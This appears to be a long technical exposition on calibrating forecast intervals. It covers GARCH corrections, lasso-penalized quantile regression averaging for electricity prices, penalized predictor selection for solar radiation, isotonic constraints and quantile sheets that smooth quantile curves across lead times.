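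The advantage shrinks with lead time because a GARCH forecast returns to its long-run level. In the numerical example, the predicted standard deviation is 2.41 one step ahead, 1.82 at eight steps and 1.41 at sixteen, even though the true value is 5. For nitrogen dioxide at 9 to 16 days, the correction barely changed the local coverage of any of the three models.

Cho and Matteson also report lower deviations for the GARCH intervals than for quantile tracking and other conformal methods, which derive their widths from past errors without assuming a distribution. This comparison depends partly on tuning. When they doubled the step size of quantile tracking, it did better than the GARCH intervals on nitrogen dioxide at all lead times beyond 4 days, for all three models. The GARCH intervals still did better on the other three series.

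The results are weaker for 95% intervals, which depend on the far tails of the fitted distribution. Coverage was 91–94% at lead times of 1 to 4 days and fell to 88–89% on the Colorado River at 9 to 16 days. Quantile tracking achieved 94–95% coverage there, but its intervals were four to six times as wide.

The correction also takes much more computation than calculating a standard deviation. Cho and Matteson used about 3,000 forecast origins per series, 16 lead times, three models and four series, which makes 576,000 forecast cases. The algorithm handles each case separately, with six candidate fits and a refit, so the total is about 4 million fits. They estimate that the whole project took roughly 100 days of processor time, including the base forecasts and the competing methods. That is 15 seconds per case, or about 2 seconds per fit, in line with the few seconds they report for one GARCH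 model.

Few forecasters would need that much computation, since most of it comes from replaying 3,000 origins. For a single series and a single model, a new set of 16 intervals takes 112 fits, or about four minutes on one processor, which is trivial for a daily forecast. For 10,000 series, each day's forecasts would take about 26 days of processor time, so the forecaster would have to spread the work over many processors or refit less often.

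## Quantile regression with a penalty on the predictors

A forecaster who adjusts the variance must also assume a shape for the error distribution, usually normal. Quantile regression instead estimates the interval's two bounds separately, each as a linear function of predictors known at the time of the forecast. It assumes no particular distribution, so it can handle skewed errors. However, it has more coefficients to estimate, and only a few past outcomes lie far enough out to help locate the bounds of a 95% interval. A penalty on the coefficients limits how closely the bounds can follow those few outcomes.

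For quantile level q, the forecaster chooses the coefficients β that minimize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_q\big(y_t-x_t^\top\beta\big)+\lambda P(\beta),$$

where ρ_q is the check loss, y_t is one of T past outcomes, x_t lists the predictors available at the forecast origin, P is the penalty and λ is its strength. A 95% interval takes two fits, at q = 0.025 and q = 0.975. In the direct approach, the forecaster also fits a separate regression for each lead time k, pairing the predictors at each origin with the outcome k steps later. A horizon of 36 months then takes 72 fits.

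If the only predictor is a constant and the outcomes are past forecast errors, the solution is the sample quantile of those errors, and every interval has the same width. Electricity forecasters call this historical simulation. With more predictors, the width can change from one forecast to the next. Suppose the only predictor besides the constant is a point forecast x of the electricity price, and the fitted lower and upper bounds are −1 + 0.8x and 2 + 1.1x. The interval runs from 39 to 57 when the forecast is 50, and from 79 to 112 when it is 100. The second interval is almost twice as wide because the upper bound has a steeper slope.

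The predictors can be recent values of the series, weather variables such as cloud cover, or several point forecasts of the same outcome. When the predictors are point forecasts, energy forecasters call the method quantile regression averaging. The two best teams in the price track of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 used variants of it. The method becomes unreliable with more than a few forecasts, so Uniejewski and Weron (2019) added a penalty in *Regularized Quantile Regression Averaging for probabilistic electricity price forecasting*. *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies* (Uniejewski, 2023) reprints the final version, from 2021.

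### The fit as a linear program

The check loss has a kink at zero, so quantile regression has no closed-form solution like that of least squares. But the forecaster can rewrite it as a linear program, which means minimizing a linear function under linear constraints. To do this, split each error into a positive part $u_t^+$ and a negative part $u_t^-$, neither of which may be below zero. Without a penalty, the problem becomes

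$$\min \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[q\,u_t^+ + (1-q)\,u_t^-\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_t = x_t^\top\beta + u_t^+ - u_t^-.$$

An error of 3 can be written as 3 − 0 or 5 − 2. The first adds 3q to the sum, and the second adds 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2, which is larger at every q. At the minimum, one of the two parts is therefore always zero, and the sum equals the check loss.

The lasso, a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, allows the same trick. Write each coefficient as $\beta_j=\beta_j^+-\beta_j^-$ with both parts at least zero, and add

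$$\lambda\sum_{j}\big(\beta_j^+ + \beta_j^-\big)$$

to the function to minimize. A coefficient of −0.4 costs 0.4λ, as it should, and everything is still linear. Forecasters usually leave the intercept out of this sum, because shrinking it would pull the bound towards zero for no good reason.

Uniejewski and Weron solved their lasso problem with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. In *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) count 2(M + T + 1) variables and T constraints for M predictors and T past outcomes. With 25 predictors and 364 days of data, there are 780 variables and 364 constraints. Standard solvers need each coefficient split into positive and negative parts even without a penalty, so the lasso changes only the function being minimized and makes a single fit no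 larger.

### Why the bounds need a penalty more than the median does

A linear program has a solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. In unpenalized quantile regression, the fitted surface at such a corner passes exactly through at least as many past outcomes as it has coefficients. With 25 predictors and an intercept, it passes through 26 of the 364 outcomes.

At the median this does little harm, since about 170 outcomes lie on each side. At the 2.5% level, however, at most nine outcomes can lie below the surface at the minimum, and almost three times as many lie exactly on it. When similar situations recur, the new outcomes will fall on both sides of the surface, so more than the intended 2.5% will fall below the bound.

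The large-sample theory of quantile regression points the same way. If f is the density of the errors at their q-quantile, the standard errors of the coefficients are proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{f}.$$

For normal errors, the large-sample standard error of an unpenalized quantile estimate is 2.1 times as large at the 97.5% level as at the median, and 3.0 times as large at the 99% level. For exponential errors, which have a longer upper tail, it is 6.2 times as large at the 97.5% level as at the median.

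Correlated predictors add to the problem. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, point out that point forecasts of the same price are bound to be highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.99 between two predictors, the standard errors of their coefficients are about seven times as large as with uncorrelated ones. The fit might then give two forecasts the weights 8 and −7. If both forecasts are 50, the weighted sum is also 50, but if they are 52 and 50, it is 66.

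Lipiecki and Uniejewski's results for German electricity prices show the effect of the penalty at several levels. They used 25 point forecasts as predictors, fitted the regressions to the latest 364 days, and tested them on prices from 2020 to 2024. The table gives the average check loss of the two bounds, where lower is better.

| Method | 98% | 96% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.002 | 1.603 | 2.925 | 4.425 |
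| Quantile regression, no penalty | 1.088 | 1.566 | 2.760 | 4.227 |
| Quantile regression, lasso | 0.788 | 1.266 | 2.416 | 3.853 |

The lasso reduced the loss by 9% for the 80% intervals and by 28% for the 98% intervals. Without a penalty, quantile regression with 25 predictors was better than historical simulation, which uses no predictors beyond the point forecast, for the 80% intervals but worse for the 98% intervals.

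### What each penalty does to the coefficients

The three common penalties are

$$\text{ridge: } \sum_j\beta_j^2, \qquad \text{lasso: } \sum_j|\beta_j|, \qquad \text{elastic net: } a\sum_j|\beta_j|+(1-a)\sum_j\beta_j^2,$$

with a between 0 and 1. All three shrink the coefficients, but only the lasso and the elastic net set some of them to exactly zero. To see why, suppose the coefficient of predictor j is zero and the forecaster considers changing it by a small amount b. The check loss then changes by about $-b\,g_j$, where

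$$g_j=\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_{tj}\,\big(q-1\{u_t<0\}\big)$$

and u_t is the current error. The lasso charges λ|b| for the change, so it is worth making only if |g_j| exceeds λ. Otherwise the predictor stays out of the model. Ridge charges λb², which for a small enough b is less than any gain. Almost every predictor therefore gets a coefficient, however small.

The penalties also differ in how they handle similar predictors. Suppose two forecasts are identical and their weights should sum to 1. The ridge penalty is λ if one forecast gets all the weight but only λ/2 if each gets half, so ridge divides the weight equally. The lasso penalty is λ either way, so the split is arbitrary. When forecasts are merely similar, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and the one it keeps can change with one more day of data. The elastic net still removes useless predictors, but its squared term tends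 to spread the weight among similar ones.

Ridge and the elastic net have squared terms that make the fit a quadratic program, so the forecaster needs a different solver. The electricity studies all use the lasso, which suits them because many of their forecasts are nearly redundant.

*Global Variable Selection for Quantile Regression* (2025) also describes the adaptive lasso, which gives each coefficient its own penalty weight. The weight is commonly the inverse of the coefficient's size in a preliminary fit, so a predictor with a coefficient of 0.5 in that fit has a tenth of the penalty weight of one with 0.05. This shrinks the coefficients of important predictors less, but the preliminary fit is noisy in the tails.

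All these penalties depend on units. If a predictor changes from megawatts to kilowatts, its coefficient becomes a thousand times smaller and the lasso hardly penalizes it. Forecasters therefore usually divide each predictor by its standard deviation. Point forecasts of the same price already share a unit, but λ still depends on the currency. Converting all prices from euros to złoty at 4.4 to the euro multiplies the check loss by 4.4 and leaves the weights unchanged, so λ must be 4.4 times as large to give the same fit.

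### Choosing the strength of the penalty

When λ is zero, the fit is unpenalized and its intervals tend to be too narrow. When λ is very large, only the intercept remains, so the bound is a sample quantile of past outcomes. Its coverage may be right on average, but it doesn't depend on the predictors for the day being forecast. The best λ lies in between and depends on the data.

One way to find it is cross-validation, which tests each candidate λ on data that the fit has not used. For forecasts, the test data should come after the training data. With 364 days of data, the forecaster can proceed as follows:

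1. Fit the regression to days 1–208 with each candidate λ, and compute the check loss on days 209–260.
2. Repeat with days 1–260 for fitting and 261–312 for testing, then with days 1–312 and 313–364.
3. Add up the losses on the three test blocks, pick the λ with the lowest total, and refit to all 364 days.

If the training data also include the days just after a test block, the test is easier than a real forecast because errors on neighbouring days resemble each other. Cross-validation may then favour too weak a penalty. Training only on earlier days avoids this but leaves fewer days for testing. The three blocks have 156 days, on which only about four outcomes should fall below a 2.5% bound, so the choice of λ for that bound is noisy.

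An information criterion avoids the test blocks. It takes the loss on the training data and adds a charge for each predictor in the model. Uniejewski and Weron use a version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for quantile regression,

$$\text{BIC}(\lambda)=\log\Big(\sum_t\rho_q(u_t)\Big)+m\,\frac{\log n}{2n}\,\log p,$$

where m is the number of non-zero coefficients, n the number of past outcomes and p the number of candidate predictors. With n = 364 and p = 25, the charge is 0.026 per predictor. An extra predictor therefore has to reduce the training loss by at least 2.6% to be worth including. With 20 candidate values of λ, the BIC takes 20 fits for each quantile. Cross-validation with seven blocks takes 140, plus the final refit.

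The appropriate λ depends on the quantile level, because the quantity $g_j$, which has to exceed λ before a predictor can enter the model, varies much less in the tails. For a useless predictor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and independent outcomes, the standard deviation of $g_j$ is $\sqrt{Tq(1-q)}$. With 364 days, this is 9.5 at the median and 3.0 at the 97.5% level. To exclude about 95% of useless predictors, λ therefore has to be about 19 at the median but only 6 at the 97.5% level, even though noise is a bigger problem for the bounds.

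Suppose the forecaster uses 19 for both. In a model with only an intercept, $g_j$ at the 97.5% level is the sum of the predictor over the about nine outcomes above the bound. To enter the model, the predictor has to average about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean on those days. Few useful predictors are that extreme, so the bound will be nearly constant, even on days when the predictors should widen the interval. If the forecaster uses 6 for both, the bounds are fine, but about half of the useless predictors can enter the model for the median.

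### Combining 25 forecasts of the electricity price

Uniejewski and Weron tested the lasso on hourly prices from the day-ahead auctions of the Polish Power Exchange and Nord Pool, the Nordic market. The Polish data run from late 2014 to 2019, and the Nord Pool data from 2013 to 2019. Coal provides most of Poland's electricity, while hydropower is the largest source in the Nordic market.

All 25 predictors are price forecasts from the same simple model, a linear regression of the price on earlier prices, the day of the week, and forecasts of demand and generation. They differ only in the length of history used to estimate the coefficients, which ranges from 56 to 728 days in steps of 28. A shorter history lets the model adapt faster to new conditions but makes its coefficients less stable. A history of around 100 days gave the lowest average absolute error in both markets, but a forecaster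 could hardly have known this in advance.

For each hour of the day, they then regressed the price on the 25 forecasts at 99 quantile levels, from 1% to 99%, using the latest 364 days. They repeated this every day and sorted each hour's 99 predicted quantiles in case any had crossed. For one value of λ, a day's forecasts take 24 × 99 = 2,376 regressions. The test period was 825 days for Poland and 1,464 for Nord Pool.

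They compared 29 competitors without a penalty:

- quantile regression on all 25 forecasts;
- quantile regression on one forecast at a time, which gives 25 competitors;
- two averages of those 25 distributions, one over the quantiles at each level and one over the probabilities at each price;
- quantile regression on the average of the 25 forecasts.

For the lasso, they chose λ separately for each quantile level and hour from 19 values ranging from 0.1 to 1,000. They tried two selection methods, the BIC and seven-fold cross-validation with 52 days per fold. The cross-validation does not preserve the time order.

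Most methods produced 90% intervals that were too narrow. The average over probabilities had the best overall coverage in Poland, at 90.45%. But overall coverage can hide large errors at particular hours, so Uniejewski and Weron also applied the Kupiec test to each hour. This test assumes hits are independent and rejects an interval if its empirical coverage is too far from nominal. At the 1% significance level, a 90% interval passes if its coverage is within about 2.7 percentage points of nominal in Poland and 2.0 points in the longer Nordic test period. The table gives the number of hours, out of 24, at which each method passed.

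| Method | Poland, 90% | Poland, 50% | Nord Pool, 90% | Nord Pool, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over quantiles | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Average over probabilities | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Regression on average forecast | 11 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Lasso, λ = 77 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Lasso, λ from BIC | 12 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| Lasso, λ from cross-validation | 12 | 19 | 17 | 21 |

The method with the best overall coverage in Poland passed at only two of the 24 hours, while perfectly calibrated intervals would pass at nearly all of them. Nearly all the methods had intervals that were too narrow at night and too wide during the day, and these errors happened to cancel out in the average over probabilities. The lasso did much better on the 50% intervals, but on the 90% intervals in Poland it was only slightly ahead of a single regression on the average forecast and failed at about half the hours.

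The best competitor, the average over probabilities, had a mean check loss across all 99 quantile levels of 6.18 in Poland and 0.73 at Nord Pool. The lasso with the best λ reduced these losses by 2% to 3%, to 6.05 and 0.71. In Poland, the lasso did better than all the competitors at every λ above 10.

Uniejewski and Weron picked the best λ, the value of 77, after seeing the test results, so its scores somewhat overstate the accuracy a forecaster could have expected. Choosing λ by BIC or cross-validation used only past data and was about as accurate. In a statistical test of predictive ability, no method was significantly better than the BIC version, and Uniejewski and Weron recommend it because it takes far fewer fits than cross-validation.

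A single λ did well on average check loss, but this is a poor test of whether λ needs to be chosen separately for each level, because losses are much smaller in the tails. For normal errors, the levels from 1% to 5% and from 95% to 99% together contribute only 2.4% of the average, so a λ that suits the middle of the distribution can score well even if it is wrong for the bounds of a 90% interval. The coverage of the 90% intervals is more relevant, and there too λ = 77 did at least as well as the automatic choices. But this comparison favours λ = 77, because it was chosen with hindsight.

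They also calculated what the forecasts would earn the owner of a battery who buys one megawatt-hour when power is cheap and sells 0.8 when it is expensive. In the Polish market, a strategy based on point forecasts earned 37,722 złoty over the test period. When the limit prices came from the 20% and 80% quantiles, the average over probabilities earned 44,088 złoty and the lasso with the BIC earned 45,396. Most of the gain therefore came from using quantiles, and the penalty raised earnings by a further 3%. With the 15% and 85% quantiles, the lasso with the BIC earned slightly less than the average over probabilities.

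Uniejewski's dissertation concludes that the lasso overcomes the problem of narrow intervals. Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, states more cautiously that the penalty clearly lowers the check loss but does not completely solve the problem. The coverage results support this later view.

Another way to handle many similar forecasts is to summarize them before the regression. Maciejowska and colleagues take 673 forecasts from a single model fitted to different lengths of history and compute their principal components, the weighted sums that capture most of the variation among them. The components are uncorrelated, so the regression can use a few of them in place of the whole set and needs no penalty. The researchers use the BIC to choose how many to keep. Earlier work had recommended only one, which is nearly the same as averaging the forecasts, but here using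 up to six improved accuracy. They also standardize each hour's forecasts by their mean and spread before the regression, so the intervals widen when the forecasts disagree, much as in EMOS.

### Choosing predictors for solar radiation

In the electricity studies, every predictor is a forecast of the outcome. Weather models also forecast cloud cover, humidity, temperature and many other variables that may help to predict the errors. *Statistical postprocessing of ensemble global radiation forecasts with penalized quantile regression* (Ben Bouallègue, 2017) uses a penalty to choose among them. The outcome is the hourly average of global radiation, the total sunlight reaching the ground, which is the main weather variable behind solar power production.

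The forecasts came from COSMO-DE-EPS, an ensemble system of the German Weather Service. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes it as having 20 members on a 2.8-kilometre grid covering Germany and parts of neighbouring countries.

Ben Bouallègue compared two designs. The basic one had two predictors for each quantile: the ensemble's own estimate of that quantile and a variable describing the sun's position. The sun's position is an obvious predictor because it limits how much radiation can arrive, and therefore how large the errors can be. The second design started from a large pool of ensemble outputs and used a penalty to select the useful ones.

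Both designs gave reliable forecasts at every probability level tested, and both were considerably more skilful than the raw ensemble. Two well-chosen predictors were therefore enough for calibration here. The penalized selection was still worthwhile because it added weather variables with information the basic design lacked, which narrowed the intervals without reducing coverage.

Each regression gives the quantiles for one hour, but a grid operator may also need to know whether morning cloud is likely to last into the afternoon. In *Verification and post-processing of ensemble weather forecasts for renewable energy applications*, Ben Bouallegue (2017) therefore uses quantile regression with selected predictors as the first of two steps. The second step combines the calibrated quantiles into scenarios for the whole day, using past errors and how the ensemble members change from hour to hour.

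A later test on direct solar radiation, reported in an abstract from the *6th International Conference Energy & Meteorology* (2019), added higher powers of the radiation forecast as predictors to capture non-linear effects. The summary scores hardly changed, but on some days the calibrated forecasts behaved abnormally, which could cause trouble in an operational system. Powers are risky because they magnify unusual values. If a forecast is 1.5 times the largest value in the training data, its cube is 3.4 times the largest cube. A penalty chosen for its average loss offers little protection against a failure that happens on only a few days a year.

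*Calibration of DNI quantile regression*, a set of slides on forecasting direct radiation, reports better results with 60 days of training data than with 30.

### Order constraints instead of a penalty

When all the predictors are forecasts of the outcome, no quantile of the outcome should fall if one forecast rises and the others stay the same. In a linear model, this means that no coefficient except the intercept may be negative. Lipiecki and Uniejewski use this constraint instead of a penalty and call the method isotonic (order-preserving) quantile regression averaging.

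The non-negativity constraint rules out pairs of weights such as 8 and −7, which are the main danger when forecasts are similar. It also removes predictors, since coefficients that would have been negative tend to become exactly zero. The forecaster doesn't need to choose λ. In the linear program, the forecaster deletes the negative parts $\beta_j^-$ of the coefficients, which reduces the number of variables from 780 to 755.

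For the test on German prices, Lipiecki and Uniejewski trained 25 small neural networks of identical design, which differed only through the randomness of training. They sorted the 25 forecasts for each hour, so the first predictor was always the minimum and the last was always the maximum. On average, the isotonic method kept 14.2% of the predictors and the lasso kept 12.3%, or three to four of the 25. Both methods chose the extreme forecasts most often, with the minimum more common for low quantiles and the maximum for high ones. If the lower bound depends on the minimum and the upper bound on the maximum, the interval widens when the networks disagree.

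The isotonic method was about as accurate as the lasso. The average check loss of its bounds was 0.9% lower than the lasso's for the 98% intervals and 0.3% to 0.6% higher for the 96%, 90% and 80% intervals, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Over all 99 levels, its loss was 4% to 10% lower than that of unpenalized quantile regression, depending on the year. Its coverage errors were slightly smaller than those of every other method in the study.

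Computing one day of forecasts on one thread of a laptop processor took about 20 seconds with the isotonic method, 30 seconds with unpenalized quantile regression and 600 seconds with the lasso. The lasso took 20 times as long as the unpenalized version because Lipiecki and Uniejewski tried 20 values of λ for each percentile. A forecaster who kept the same λ for several weeks would avoid most of this extra time.

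Uniejewski notes that other researchers have gone further and required the weights to sum to one. Without an intercept, this would be too strict for wide intervals, because a weighted average of the forecasts cannot lie outside their range. If all 25 forecasts are between 48 and 52, so are both interval bounds, however large past errors have been. Lipiecki and Uniejewski keep an intercept and let the weights sum to any amount.

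The order constraint is less useful for a pool of weather variables because the forecaster has to know the direction of every effect in advance. Cloud cover reduces radiation, so the forecaster can reverse its sign, but some effects have no fixed direction. A warmer day raises electricity demand in summer, when people use air conditioning, and lowers it in winter, when they need less heating. A penalty is safer for such predictors because it limits the size of a coefficient without fixing its sign.

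## Quantile curves across lead times

In the electricity studies, every regression was fitted to 364 past outcomes. A forecaster with five calibration windows has only five errors at each lead time, and the choice of predictors can't make up for that. But errors 12 months ahead should be distributed much like errors 11 or 13 months ahead, so the forecaster can fit each quantile as a smooth curve over lead times, penalizing the roughness of the curve instead of the size of its coefficients.

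### Why separate fits are ragged and can cross

If the forecaster estimates the two bounds separately at each lead time from five errors, the 2.5% quantile is the smallest error and the 97.5% quantile is the largest. A sixth error, drawn independently from the same distribution, is equally likely to take any of the six ranks. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains it with probability 4/6, or about 67%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

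The bounds would also jump up and down from one lead time to the next, even if forecasts were equally hard at every lead time. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of five errors is 1.16 on average, well below the correct upper bound of 1.96, and it has a standard deviation of 0.67.

Fitting a smooth curve for each level removes most of the jumps, but the curves can cross. At a single lead time, sample quantiles are always in the right order because they come from one sorted list. Two separately fitted curves depend on different errors, so they can have different slopes. Suppose the fitted 90% quantile at lead time k is 0.5 + 0.05k and the fitted 95% quantile is 0.9 + 0.03k. The curves meet at k = 20, and at k = 36 the 90% quantile is 2.30 and the 95% quantile is 1.98, which is impossible for any distribution.

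The same can happen with other predictors. The two bounds for the electricity price in the earlier example, −1 + 0.8x and 2 + 1.1x, cross when the point forecast x is −10, and electricity prices sometimes fall that low.

Crossing is always local, however. Raising the level from q₁ to q₂ changes the check loss of an error u by exactly (q₂ − q₁)u. Let m₁ and m₂ be the curves that minimize the penalized loss at the two levels, with the same penalty. At q₁, m₂ cannot have a lower loss than m₁, and at q₂, m₁ cannot have a lower loss than m₂. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

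$$(q_2-q_1)\sum_t\big[m_2(k_t)-m_1(k_t)\big]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where the sum runs over all past errors and $k_t$ is the lead time of error t. Averaged over the lead times in the data, the curve for the higher level is therefore never below the other. For straight lines, this means that they are in order at the average lead time, 18.5 in the example, and can be out of order only towards one end of the horizon.

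### Sorting and explicit constraints

The simplest fix is to sort the fitted quantiles at each lead time, as Uniejewski and Weron did for each hour's electricity prices. Sorting never increases the total check loss. If the fit puts the q₁-quantile at a and the q₂-quantile at a lower value b, with q₁ < q₂, swapping them reduces the summed loss by (q₂ − q₁)(a − b), whatever the outcome. In the example at k = 36, the reduction is 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016. Isotonic projection, a related method, replaces the two crossed values with their average, 2.14.

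Both methods act only where the curves have crossed. Near the crossing point, the two quantiles remain almost equal, which implies that outcomes rarely fall between them. The sorted curves also have a kink there, and the noise that caused the crossing remains.

The forecaster can instead fit all the levels together and require the quantiles to be in order. With seven levels and 36 lead times, this adds 6 × 36 = 216 constraints of the form μ(k; q₁) ≤ μ(k; q₂) for adjacent levels q₁ < q₂, where μ(k; q) is the q-quantile at lead time k. The problem is still a linear program if the penalty is linear. This approach suits lead times because the quantiles only have to be in order at each lead time. With 25 continuous predictors, each limited to a range, linear quantiles have to be in order at all 2²⁵ (more than 33 million) corners of the region, so the forecaster needs a more compact way to state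 the constraints.

### Quantile sheets

A quantile sheet is a single surface that contains all the quantile curves. Its height at lead time k and level q is μ(k; q). Cutting the surface at q = 0.975 gives the upper bound at every lead time, and cutting it at k = 12 gives the whole distribution of errors 12 steps ahead. If the surface rises with q at every lead time, the curves cannot cross.

The surface is a weighted sum of B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of cubic pieces. Each bump is zero outside a short stretch, neighbouring bumps overlap, and all of them add up to 1 at every point. One set of bumps, $B_i$, lies along the lead times and another, $\breve B_l$, along the levels:

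$$\mu(k;q)=\sum_i\sum_l a_{il}\,B_i(k)\,\breve B_l(q).$$

With ten bumps in one direction and eight in the other, there are 80 coefficients, and each is roughly the height of the surface near its pair of bumps. To find them, the forecaster minimizes

$$\sum_t\sum_j\rho_{q_j}\big(R_t-\mu(k_t;q_j)\big)+\lambda_k\sum_{i,l}\big(a_{i+1,l}-2a_{il}+a_{i-1,l}\big)^2+\lambda_q\sum_{i,l}\big(a_{i,l+1}-2a_{il}+a_{i,l-1}\big)^2,$$

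where $R_t$ is a past error and the $q_j$ form a grid of levels. The expressions in brackets after the check loss are second differences, which measure bending. Coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line and have a second difference of 0. Coefficients of 1, 3 and 2 have a second difference of −3 and add 9 to the sum. The penalty lets the forecaster use plenty of bumps without getting a wobbly surface. The two strengths are separate because the surface may need more smoothing in one direction than in the other, and the forecaster can choose both by cross-validation.

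Strong smoothing across quantile levels can make the outer intervals too narrow. As $\lambda_q$ grows, the fitted quantiles at each lead time approach a straight line in q, which corresponds to a uniform distribution and so has no tails. If the errors are standard normal and the grid of levels is fine and even, the best such line puts the 97.5% quantile at 1.47 instead of 1.96, so the nominal 95% interval covers only 86% of the errors.

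The sheet's inventors fit it by repeatedly reweighted least squares, which replaces one hard problem with a series of easy ones. The idea is that |u| equals u²/|u|, so an absolute loss is a squared loss with a weight of 1/|u|. The errors are unknown until the surface is fitted, so the forecaster proceeds in rounds:

1. Fit a first surface with equal weights.
2. Compute the residual r of each past error from the current surface at each level.
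3. Give the residual a weight of $q/\sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon^2}$ if the error lies above the surface and $(1-q)/\sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon^2}$ otherwise. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.
4. Refit the surface by weighted least squares with the same penalties, and return to step 2 until it stops changing.

For a single curve, step 4 has the closed form

$$\hat a=(B^\top VB+\lambda D^\top D)^{-1}B^\top V R,$$

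where the rows of B hold the values of the bumps, V has the weights on its diagonal, D takes second differences, and R holds the past errors. The formula resembles ridge regression, with the penalty on bends instead of on size.

A sample of three errors, −1, 0 and 4, shows how rounds of reweighting approach a quantile. Equal weights give the mean, 1. The distances from 1 are 2, 1 and 3, so for the median the new weights are proportional to 1/2, 1 and 1/3, and the weighted mean is 0.45. The next two rounds give 0.14 and 0.02. The estimate approaches the median, 0, because the weight of the middle error grows as the estimate gets closer to it.

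The basic criterion does not force the surface to rise with q, but the method's developers found that it did whenever they chose the smoothing by cross-validation. To make this more certain, a forecaster can add a penalty that applies only where a coefficient is lower than its neighbour at the next lower level of q.

The sheet's inventors compared it with separately fitted spline curves on the body mass index of 500 Dutch boys aged 0 to 20. The separate curves still crossed in a few places after considerable fine-tuning. When software chose their smoothness automatically, they crossed often and were too wiggly, especially away from the median. The comparison somewhat favours the sheet, because the inventors set its smoothing by hand. The comparison also used far more data than a forecaster would get from a handful of calibration windows.

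### Applying the sheet to forecast errors

Bonas and colleagues use a quantile sheet to calibrate their forecasts of the tropical Pacific. They compress each month's temperature map into 20 coefficients, one for each of the main spatial patterns, and the echo state network forecasts those. They calibrate each coefficient separately and then rebuild the map. For each coefficient, they take these steps:

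1. Forecast five windows of 36 months, which together run from January 2001 to December 2015, and subtract the forecasts from the outcomes.
2. In each window, fit smooth curves over the 36 lead times for the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles of the errors.
3. Measure the distance from the median curve to each outer curve: $L_k=\hat\mu(k;0.5)-\hat\mu(k;0.025)$ and $U_k=\hat\mu(k;0.975)-\hat\mu(k;0.5)$.
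4. Add a constant ζ to all these distances, and choose it by grid search so that the intervals have the right coverage in that window.
5. Average the adjusted distances over the five windows, and attach them to the new forecast. The interval at lead time k runs from the forecast minus the average of $L_k+\zeta$ to the forecast plus the average of $U_k+\zeta$.

The interval can be lopsided, since L and U need not be equal. This is the main advantage over the spline of Bonas and Castruccio, which assumes normal errors. Preventing curves from crossing matters less here, because the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% curves are usually far apart.

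The outer curves depend almost entirely on smoothing because each window has 36 errors, one per lead time. Only 2.5% of them, or 0.9 of an error, may lie above the upper curve, so a separately fitted 97.5% curve would have no errors above it and would touch the highest ones.

The criterion that Bonas and colleagues print for step 2 is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{36}\big(R_k-\mu(k;q)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\big(d_{i+2}\,a_{i+2}-2\,d_{i+1}\,a_{i+1}+d_i\,a_i\big)^2,$$

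where $R_k$ is the error at lead time k, the $a_i$ are the B-spline coefficients of the curve for level q, and the $d_i$ are penalty weights. Taken literally, this cannot estimate quantiles. The level q appears only as a label on the curve, so the solution is the same at every level: a smoothed mean of the errors. The quantile sheet supplies the missing part. In each round of the fit, the first term needs the weights from step 3 of the reweighting, which depend on q and on which side of the curve each error lies. With those weights, the first term approximates the check loss.

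### A penalty that grows with lead time

The penalty weights are where Bonas and colleagues depart from the original sheet, which in effect sets them all to 1. They use

$$d_i=\frac{i}{\xi},\qquad i=1,\dots,s,$$

where s is the number of B-splines over lead time and ξ is a positive constant. The penalty therefore applies to the second differences of $i\,a_i/\xi$, not of $a_i$ itself. Writing one of them out gives

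$$\frac{(i+2)a_{i+2}-2(i+1)a_{i+1}+i\,a_i}{\xi}=\frac{(i+1)\,(a_{i+2}-2a_{i+1}+a_i)+(a_{i+2}-a_i)}{\xi}.$$

The first part is the usual penalty on bends, multiplied by a factor that grows with lead time. With ten B-splines, a bend such as 0, 1, 0 is penalized about 20 times as heavily at the far end of the horizon as at the near end. This is meant to stop the curves from swinging back towards each other at long lead times, where a few small errors might otherwise narrow the interval.

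The second part penalizes slope as well. The whole penalty is zero only for coefficients of the form $a_i=b+c/i$, which change quickly at first and then level off. With a strong penalty, the interval therefore tends to widen over the early lead times and then keep a nearly constant width. This shape is plausible for ocean temperatures, whose forecast errors cannot grow forever, but less so for a random walk.

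The penalty favors intervals that widen with lead time but doesn't guarantee them. The formula $b+c/i$ can fall as easily as rise, so if the errors in a window shrink with lead time, the interval may too. Bonas and Castruccio's monotone spline prevents this. Bonas and colleagues report that their intervals did widen in practice.

The constant ξ divides every weight, so doubling it has the same effect as dividing λ by four. The forecaster therefore needs to tune only λ/ξ².

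### What the constant ζ adds

Suppose the forecasts run too cold throughout one window, so that all the errors lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The fitted median is about 1.0, and the outer curves are about 0.2 away from it. Steps 1 to 3 then give an interval of ±0.2 around the forecast, which contains none of the outcomes. The fitted quantiles match the errors, but measuring distances from the median discards their shared shift. Setting ζ to 1.0 widens the interval to ±1.2, which contains all the outcomes.

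The constant adds back the errors that affect a whole window, which may be the largest ones for a slow process like El Niño. It also corrects for outer curves that heavy smoothing has pulled inwards, but it cannot shift the interval up or down. In the example, an interval from 0.8 to 1.2 above the forecast would have been enough, and the symmetric correction produces one six times as wide. The symmetric correction is the right choice if the next window is as likely to run too warm as too cold.

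A forecaster can find ζ without a grid search by computing, for each past outcome in the window, how far the nearer bound would have to move outwards to reach it. This distance is negative if the outcome is already inside the interval. The required ζ is the 95% quantile of the 36 distances. The estimate is noisy because it depends on the two or three largest distances.

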